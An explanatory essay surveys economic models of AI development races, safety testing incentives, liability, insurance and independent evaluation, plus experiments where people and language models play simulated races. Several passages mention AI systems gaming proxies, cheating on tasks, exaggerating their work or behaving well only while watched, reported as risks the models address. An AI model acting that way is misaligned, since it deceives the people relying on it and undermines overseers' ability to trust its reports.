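At 15%, both firms prefer pacing, and neither will abandon it if it expects that doing so would start a race. But if each expects the other to race, racing is stable too. The mathematics doesn't determine which outcome occurs, though experiments with people in simulated races offer some evidence. At 25%, a race in which both firms always go at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down on its own.

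At a hazard of 5% a year, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, so they would race even if they could decide together. That hazard adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept it because, in this model, they lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted some of society's losses would be more willing to pace.

Faster progress in safety favours pacing. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 4% and 8%, because the firms would give up little growth by staying level with safety. If safety starts far behind, a leader that pauses has to wait a long time, running a risk throughout, and may prefer to keep racing. The hopeful results therefore apply to firms that are near the threshold and know where it is, but nobody has measured such a threshold for real AI systems.

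Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both include a disaster shared by all players, but they lead to different conclusions. In Tan's model, the danger stays the same when one player holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down temporarily removes the danger, and its rival may slow down too. A developer's view of its own influence could therefore matter as much to its release decision as its view of the risk.

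### What rivals know about each other

Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. During that lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't quickly close. In the example above, pacing is stable with any lag if the hazard is above 20% a year. At 15%, it is stable only if the lag is at most about three years, and at 11% the limit is about six months. Below 10%, pacing is unstable even without a lag. Secrecy is therefore most likely to undermine pacing when the firms only slightly prefer it.

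Firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an embedded evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, to track what a company has built but not yet released. They assume that a model carries no risk until the firm releases it, which leaves out the danger from models that developers already use internally.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, found that knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. Each team in the model has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster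 at 0. How it values another team's success depends on the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as winning.

With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams and for five:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
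| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell when cutting safety would make the difference. When capabilities are public, the leading team sees how close the second one is and cuts safety until the second team has no reason to try to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. The risk can be higher when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, two teams run a 78% risk in the first case and a 67% risk in the second.

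The two models give different results on openness because the teams in them can do different things with the information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and the prospect of a rival's response discourages each from trying to pull ahead. Companies that release one model after another look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but a final race to build a system that would settle the contest for good might look more like Armstrong and colleagues' model.

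### More rivals, more computing power

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually increases the danger, as the figures for five teams show. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. But adding teams reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only the weakest teams take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

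Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result differently in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by modelling how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, each puts a larger proportion of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, Dziuda explains that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe will affect a firm whether or not it takes part, so it might as well try to win.

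Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make the race safer, especially in a market with few firms, because the firms can then afford to spend more on safety as well as speed. In a crowded market, the extra resources can make a disaster more likely.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects risk. Developers in the model buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety. A more capable system is also harder to make safe. In the paper's main illustration, safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. In this case, if a 1% gain in performance makes a system more than 1% less safe, expensive computing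 power reduces the risk, because developers cut back on performance more than on safety. If the loss of safety is smaller, expensive computing power raises the risk. So a tax on computing power could help or hurt, depending on how much performance gains reduce safety, which nobody knows for the most advanced models.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster very unlikely. Once its rivals can't realistically compete, the favoured developer no longer needs to hurry and can use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy may instead make disaster more likely. The large subsidy works by effectively ending the competition, and it depends on the favoured developer caring enough about disaster to use its advantage for safety.

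Not every model treats competition as a threat to safety. Tsoy, for instance, finds that some competition raises spending on it.

### Impatience, shared harm and rivalry

A developer might hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because other people bear much of the risk, or because it wants to beat its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes by putting three competing developers in the model he used to study pauses, where development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would destroy the future profits of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize for commercial leadership, and a developer has better odds of winning if it reaches the final stage of development earlier.

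Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a developer will accept it. Three developers that decide together would require a reduction of 0.25%, the monthly discount rate, because only impatience counts against waiting. A developer that decides alone would require 0.75%, because it ignores the losses of the other two. The chance of losing the prize to a rival adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing developer therefore requires a reduction of about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the three would require together.

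The three racing developers get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%. Rivalry's share of that difference depends on which of its two causes is removed first. Removing only the prize for speed would lower the risk to 12%, so rivalry would account for 91% of the difference. If each developer first had to count all the harm from its own speed, the risk would fall to 33% with the prize still in place, and rivalry would account for only 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other: a developer that counts a third of the harm will take three times the risk for the same prize.

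When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, rivalry's share is 69% or 20%, again depending on the order. In both cases, he assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. He therefore calculated how strong rivalry would have to be to explain that speed, but didn't measure how strong it is.

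The model is more informative about what a single cautious developer can achieve. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if all three followed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, however, a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up if the prize were smaller.

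Gan also considers a case in which developers publish every capability finding immediately. None of them could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and incompletely, and immediate, full publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### How far the results depend on the prize and the disaster

Most of the more pessimistic results depend on the winner taking most of the gains. With the figures used above for Tan's model, if the loser gets nothing, a player rushes to deploy once an aligned AGI is worth more than 1.25. That threshold rises to 6.25 if the loser gets 40% of the market, and neither player has any reason to rush if the loser gets half. In Gan's main scenario, the prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the race, and the risk from racing is 75%. If the prize makes up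 only a quarter, the risk falls to 49%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams know each other's capabilities and the maximum capability is 1, the risk is 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at 0.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits rise steadily with capability and there is no prize for finishing first, but firms can still race if the hazard is low enough.

The most pessimistic and most optimistic conclusions both depend on the assumption that a disaster would strike every firm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms race for something they expect to harm them, but they would stay out if that let them escape the disaster. The shared danger also lets firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model trust each other to pace themselves, since each knows that the other wants to survive.

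The two-developer example and Choi and colleagues' race depend on a large enough head start rather than a disaster that harms every developer. This makes them the better guide to ordinary misalignment, such as a model that cheats on hard tasks or exaggerates its work. In those cases, the developer responsible loses customers, and its rivals may gain them.

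## Hidden information, liability and the reward for safety

Customers reward a developer for a better-aligned model only if they can tell that it is better. They soon notice if a chatbot insults them, but they may not notice if it overstates its work on tasks they have no time to check, or behaves well only while somebody is watching. If a careful developer's model looks the same as a careless one's, both will sell for about the same price, and the careful developer will earn nothing extra for the checks it paid for.

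Suppose customers would pay 12 for a model they knew had been thoroughly checked and 8 for one they knew hadn't, and that thorough checking costs the developer 2. If half of all developers are careful but customers don't know which, customers will pay about 10 for any model. A careful developer keeps 8 after paying for the checks and a careless one keeps 10, so the careful ones have a reason to stop checking. Once they have all stopped, the price falls to 8 and every developer keeps 8, when each could have kept 10 if customers had been able to see the checks. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the bad used cars that buyers can't tell from good ones.

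### When developers will publish their results

A developer with good test results can publish them, which is sometimes enough to solve the problem of hidden information. Suppose four developers have results that would make their models worth 4, 6, 8 and 10 to a customer who saw them. If nobody publishes, customers pay the average, which is 7. The developer with the best result can get 10 by publishing, so it does. Customers now expect the other three models to be worth 6 on average, so the developer with the 8 publishes too. That lowers the average to 5, so the developer with the 6 also publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its model is worth 4.

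This breaks down if publishing is expensive. At a cost of 1.5, the developer with the 6 stays silent, because publishing would raise its price only from 5 to 6. At any cost above 3, nobody publishes. Some drawbacks of publishing are unavoidable with AI. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns tests of whether users can get past a model's safeguards, warns that publishing the exact prompts can make misuse easier. Publishing them also makes it harder to show that developers haven't trained their models on the test. The paper recommends publishing overall results and giving the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

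Silence is also uninformative if customers don't know whether a developer has any results to publish. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden fault, half of all developers run a test that catches 60% of faulty models and never fails a sound one, and developers publish only passes. A model with no published result then has about an 8% chance of being faulty. A developer whose model failed knows the model is faulty, but customers can't distinguish that developer from those that never ran the test. If customers knew that every developer had run it, they would know that a missing result meant failure. A rule requiring developers to list the tests they had run could therefore help customers, even if developers still chose which tests to run.

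### Business customers and market prices

Businesses that build a model into their products may be better judges of its safety than the public, and they have more reason to pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the supplier's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, not the supplier's. The supplier can do safety training that benefits every agency. Each agency can add its own training, and bargains separately with the supplier over the fee.

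The agencies compete on safety because fewer accidents mean lower costs and more sales. If five agencies sell very similar products and doubling safety training halves the accident rate, Tsoy's formulas imply that they do almost twice as much training as would maximise their joint profits, and about 9% more than would be best for the agencies and their customers together. If their products are less alike, they may still do more than is best for joint profits but slightly less than is best for agencies and customers together. Neither benchmark counts the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the extra training isn't necessarily wasteful.

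The supplier has a weaker incentive because it keeps only part of the gain from a safer model. If it gets half of the gain through a subscription fee, and doubling the benefit takes four times as much training, it will do only a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's profits. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, they make up the shortfall, so the chatbot is just as safe but at a higher cost. The agencies bargain with the supplier separately, though they would all gain by jointly paying it to do more training.

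Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that more training data can reduce. The agencies also know how much safety they are getting. They would have no reason to pay a supplier to remove a fault they couldn't detect.

Market prices might restrain misaligned AI even when nobody can see what it is doing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values both its firm's profit and a "proxy score", which it can raise by, for example, passing a test without writing the software the firm wanted. When agents divert more capacity to the proxy, firms have less use for human workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

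Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a disaster more likely, and that the disaster would destroy profits but not the proxy score. An agent therefore gains less from useful work as a disaster becomes more likely. Because of these two effects, the same economy can have more than one outcome. In one illustration, agents might divert either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect from one another.

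Owners who can pay for verification, such as hidden tests of an agent's work, don't necessarily buy too little of it, because if every firm verifies more, useful production grows, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable again. But Pinter finds that people would be better off if all firms moved a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. This shift would reduce diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful output.

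To estimate the magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models for plausible inputs, three times each. The central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with at most a 1.3% chance of a common disaster. However, the language models had largely assumed low diversion, and two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply disaster risks of about 68% and 83%. The mechanism also requires agents to care about their owners' profits, because an agent that cared only about its proxy score would not respond to wages.

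### Reasons not to look

In the earlier example, the developer stood to gain 10 from an aligned model or lose 100 from a misaligned one. A test that catches 60% of misaligned models was worth up to 3 to that developer, which could respond to a bad result by quietly scrapping the model. A real developer may also have to tell a regulator or its customers, delay other products that share the fault, and keep records that somebody could use against it in court.

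These consequences give developers a reason not to test. With a 5% chance of misalignment, 3% of models fail the test, and testing stops being worthwhile only when each failure brings an extra cost of 100. If 10% of aligned models also fail, the overall failure rate rises to 12.5%, and an extra cost of about 16 is enough to make testing not worthwhile. The threshold falls this far because the developer has to go through the reporting and delay after every failure, and most failures now come from aligned models.

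A developer that expects to bear little of the damage is even easier to deter from testing. If it would lose only 10 from releasing a misaligned model, losing an extra 10 when a test finds misalignment makes even a test with no false alarms worthless to it. In general, such a test is worth running only if the developer loses less from a fault it finds than from one it misses.

Developers have less reason to test a model if courts punish them more harshly for releasing one they knew was faulty, and more reason if courts treat a failure to test as negligence. Regulators can also make a bad finding less damaging to the developer by keeping early reports confidential, although customers then learn less.

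### Damage beyond what a company can pay

Making developers liable for the harm they cause seems the obvious answer to the externality. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that liability increases automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, since they often know best which ones are cost-effective. Developers and their business customers can also divide the liability by contract, but they can't make such a contract with everyone else the model might harm.

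But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Return to the model whose misalignment would cost everyone together 2,000. After the 60% test, there is a 2% chance of releasing a misaligned model. A developer that would have to pay in full faces the same expected loss of 30.5 as everyone together did, so it holds the model back. One with assets of 400 would be bankrupt long before it had paid, so it can expect

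0.95 × 10 − 0.02 × 400 = 1.5

and releases it. The cutoff is at assets of 475. Below that, the developer makes the same choice whether the damage would be 2,000 or two million. Liability can therefore work well for a faulty chatbot and badly for a catastrophe, and it gives a small company less reason for caution than a large one.

Liability has another gap besides the cap, because an injured person has to show which model caused the harm and may not be able to. Where the connection is clear, claims can still be large. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for $110 million over false search results that it blamed for $24 million in lost sales.

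### When one optimist is enough

Even developers that care only about the common good may release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Only one person needs to act, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The group can therefore take the action when it shouldn't, even if nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism.

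Suppose that releasing a model would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the developers' errors, a measure of how far off their estimates typically are. With normally distributed errors, a single developer misjudges the release as beneficial 16% of the time. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

| Developers | Chance that at least one releases |
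|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The chance is much smaller for a clearly bad release. If the harm is two standard deviations, at least one of five developers releases about 11% of the time.

These figures are for independent errors, but developers who read the same research and use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If five of them shared exactly the same error, the chance would be 16% again. The argument also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it. That fits publishing a dangerous method better than releasing a commercial model, since each developer's model has its own faults.

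Developers can correct for the curse by requiring a larger estimated benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case with four people in which the true values of possible actions vary as much as the errors in estimating them. Each person should then act only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation. With four developers and the harmful release above, this rule cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. Developers could also share their evidence or let an institution decide. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), sums up the last option as "comply in action, defy in thought".

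Requiring everyone's agreement would create the opposite problem. If each of five reviewers could block a release that was beneficial by one standard deviation, at least one would wrongly do so 58% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker where a single mistake could do irreversible harm on a very large scale, because the past successes of people who acted alone are a poor guide to such cases.

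### Optimistic developers and a two-stage rule

The developers in the unilateralist's curse are right on average. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead assumes that a developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. In its model, the developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the system is, though each additional user improves that chance by less. In a second period, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

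Here a developer may voluntarily choose a limited release because, as in Gans's model, what it learns can justify an expected loss at first. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found this implausible. They now point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group first.

But a developer left alone tries the system on too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to others and underestimates the rest. A simplified version of the model shows why taxes don't fully correct this. Using the system is worth 10 per person in each of two equally important periods, and the harm to other people is either zero or 40 per user. Society puts the chance of harm at 50%, and the developer puts it at 40%. A trial on a quarter of the population has a 50% chance of revealing whether the system is harmful, and a trial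 on a sixteenth has a 25% chance.

| What the developer pays | Share of people in the first trial |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The harm that actually occurs | 25% |
| The harm that the regulator expects | 9% |
| Best for society | 6% |

If the developer must pay for actual harm, it expects to pay too little, because it thinks harm is unlikely. At a 25% chance of harm or lower, it would release to everyone. A tax based on the regulator's estimate does better, but the developer still runs too large a trial, because it is too confident that the trial will bring good news and a profitable second period.

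A regulator that knew the developer's beliefs could set a tax that also corrected for this. But it can't observe those beliefs, and it can't rely on the developer to report them truthfully, because claiming to be more pessimistic would lower the developer's tax. A single tax rate for all developers can only be right on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the system to a trial of a set size (6% of people in the example). After seeing the trial's results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. They prove that this rule gives the best outcome for society even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Any developer at least as optimistic as society will want to go up to the limit, so the limit alone determines the size of the trial. If a release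 can't be reversed, there is no second stage, and the regulator has to permit or forbid it at the start.

The two-stage rule also works when developers can't pay for all the damage, because it doesn't depend on how much they can pay. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a tax can't exceed the developer's revenue in the period when it is due. Liability for actual harm then fails even if the developer and society agree about the risk. Regulation matters even more when users don't notice the harm. Users who expect a system to harm them will pay less for it, which gives the developer some reason to prevent the harm, but if they overlook it, the developer can charge the full price.

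"Best for society" here means best according to society's beliefs, which might be wrong. If the developer's 40% is the right figure, the ideal trial covers 25% of people, and a 6% limit is too strict. The proof also assumes that everyone can see what the trial reveals. A model that behaved well during the trial and badly afterwards would pass both stages.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

All of these remedies work better if someone other than the developer checks the model. In Fortune (2026), Freedman and Hadfield point out that drug companies don't have the final say on whether their own trial results are good enough, and public companies don't audit themselves. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded an institute that promotes independent audits, says AI companies "kind of write their own rules". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent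 AI safety audits* adds that the leading companies test their models and publish reports, but consumers and governments have to take the companies at their word.

Companies know more about their models than outsiders do, and often have more expertise in testing them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* weighs this against their conflict of interest and considers four ways to develop tests: by government, by government with contractors, by independent groups with grants, and by the companies themselves. It also notes that developing a test and conducting it can be separate jobs, though the boundary is sometimes blurred. A company might therefore help design a test that somebody else runs and reports.

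Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. An evaluator that fails its clients' models may lose those clients to one that passes them. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can mislead the public by consulting several and publishing only a favourable report. If each of five evaluators would independently approve an unfit model 16% of the time, the developer has a 58% chance of getting at least one approval. This is the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, except that here the developer profits from the mistake. Making developers register each evaluation before it starts would help. So would assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, which researchers have tried with pollution auditors.

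Supporters of private verification want the state to set safety goals and license competing organisations to certify that developers meet them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports their argument that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies do, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. Private verifiers, they say, are closer to the technology, and competition should keep their standards current. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, compares this to an independent crash test.

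LawAI objects that under most of these proposals, including the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers might then compete by being lenient. The power to revoke verifiers' licences would limit this only if the state could recognise lenient verifiers, and proponents of private verification start from the premise that agencies lack that expertise. Some proposals also protect certified developers from lawsuits. That removes one reason for caution, so it improves safety only if certification is stricter than the liability it replaces.

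LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to assess the risk properly. It may also have a reason to care about harm that no single client would count. LawAI compares this with fire insurance, where a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection.

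Insurers have so far been wary. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this mainly to hidden information, because insurers can't see whether the safeguards a client claims to have actually exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers in that market learned to price the risk but never learned to reduce it or developed a way to verify their clients' defences. A large enough catastrophe would also bankrupt the insurer, so insurance raises the cap on what a developer can pay but doesn't remove it.

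Brundage suggests that large businesses might also insist on audits before buying a model (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). These buyers have more incentive to check for faults that would hurt them than for faults that would harm others.

### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

An audit can report only problems that somebody has thought to look for. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the AI safety writer Wei Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Dai expects leaders to hold back a model while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well release one whose problems they don't recognize.

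Dai thinks that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, and that working on a visible one may do harm. For example, if a visible problem will take three years to solve and a hidden one will take five, leaders who release an AI as soon as they see nothing wrong will do so in year 3, with two years of work left on the hidden problem. If researchers solve the visible problem a year sooner, the release moves to year 2, with three years of work left. If they instead get leaders to understand the hidden problem, the release waits until year 5, when both problems are solved.

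Dai acknowledges a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may need to solve visible problems first to learn how to solve the hidden ones. Aligning today's models might teach researchers how to align much more capable ones. If so, time spent on the visible problem also shortens the work on the hidden one, and the two can't be counted separately as they are in the example. Making problems visible is also difficult. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists many attempts, including one to draw attention to people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Dai doubts that even a maximum effort would get all of these problems across.

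Leaders might also release a model despite a problem they know about. If they knew of a 20% chance of catastrophe but expected a rival to go ahead, competition might still push them to release. Similarly, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model fully know the danger and still race when the hazard is low enough.

This objection changes Dai's advice as well as the prediction. If competition fixes the release at year 2 whatever the leaders know, solving the visible problem by then makes the model safer without bringing the release forward. Explaining the hidden problem does not delay the release, though it may still persuade somebody to work on it. Whether researchers should follow Dai's advice therefore depends on how often a known problem stops a release.

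## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Economic models only describe what calculating developers would do, and sometimes they allow more than one outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, two firms facing a moderate hazard might race or pace each other, depending on what each expects of the other. Researchers have therefore put people, and more recently language models, into simplified races to see what they choose.

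### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people who signed up online and told them that each represented a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Players also earned a little experimental currency each round, with 100 units worth £2. The set-up simplifies the formal race model in *To regulate or not* (2019).

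| Player's pay for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, and tied players won 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind did not face this risk.

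By Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, players who make the same choice in every round can expect to earn these amounts:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, choosing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, these players do best by matching their rival's choice, and both earn far more if both choose Safe.

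Players could also mix their choices, which made cutting corners more tempting than it appears from the table. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, the winner would then have only a 10% chance of a setback and would earn about 99 units on average instead of 59.

### How people played

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. These people chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

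Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble made no detectable difference.

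The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. People in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly more often in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, so the level of risk may not explain the whole gap.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, players copy the strategies that earn the most, and Unsafe play drops almost to zero once the maximum risk is well above 60%. The model's predictions come close to the real players' behavior only when the modeled players act largely at random.

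### Rivals' choices and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than preregistered results, because a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were then about 1.8 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into a 65% chance. The 1.8 applies to a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was about level with the rival. Simpler regressions gave estimates as high as 2.4.

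The preregistered type of regression estimates it at only 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. This regression gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, so it mostly compares rounds within a pair. The larger estimates may be partly due to some pairs playing Unsafe more throughout, although the players in those pairs could have pushed each other into that.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. In a simpler regression that doesn't separate players by their previous choices, players who were ahead were, if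 anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. One reason is that choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were choosing Unsafe anyway.

Earlier experiments also support the idea. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work on contests, including experiments by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) and Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), in which people often took more risk when it could improve their standing, when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the prize. The effect varied with the contest's rules, gender, and whether people had won or lost before. Few of these experiments included a risk that built up as a player went faster. Zizzo (2002) came closest, with a patent race run over repeated rounds.

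Every participant had a rival, and the researchers varied only the size of the risk, so none of the regressions shows that competition made people less careful. An experiment that had some people develop the technology alone would test the effect of competition more directly.

### From a £2 prize to a company

Participants received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn up to £5 more. People may gamble more freely with a £2 prize than an executive would with a company, though the executive also has far more to gain.

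A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this design to isolate individual incentives, but it leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to expect developers to be less cautious than society would want. Some players might have taken less risk if Unsafe choices had cost bystanders money, and others might have taken more if bystanders had covered part of the players' losses.

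The players were also anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, so they had no reputation to protect after the race and no way to promise restraint or negotiate a joint slowdown. No board, regulator or worried colleague could overrule them. Reputation, communication and oversight might all make real developers more careful, although a board could also press for speed.

The experiment's biggest limitation for studying alignment checks may be that players knew the risk exactly and couldn't pay to learn more about it. "Unsafe" stands for cutting corners in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a developer would spend on tests or how long it would wait for better ones.

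Role-playing games include more of this setting but are harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has run and refined since 2019, participants play company executives and government leaders. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". The firms emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Races emerged even though the firms had to answer to governments. But participants in a game about developing advanced AI may expect a race and act accordingly.

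### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate at which models chose Unsafe ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. People were near the middle, at 56%.

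The models also differed in how they responded to risk. These are the rates over whole races for five of them, with people's rates from the second round onwards for comparison:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
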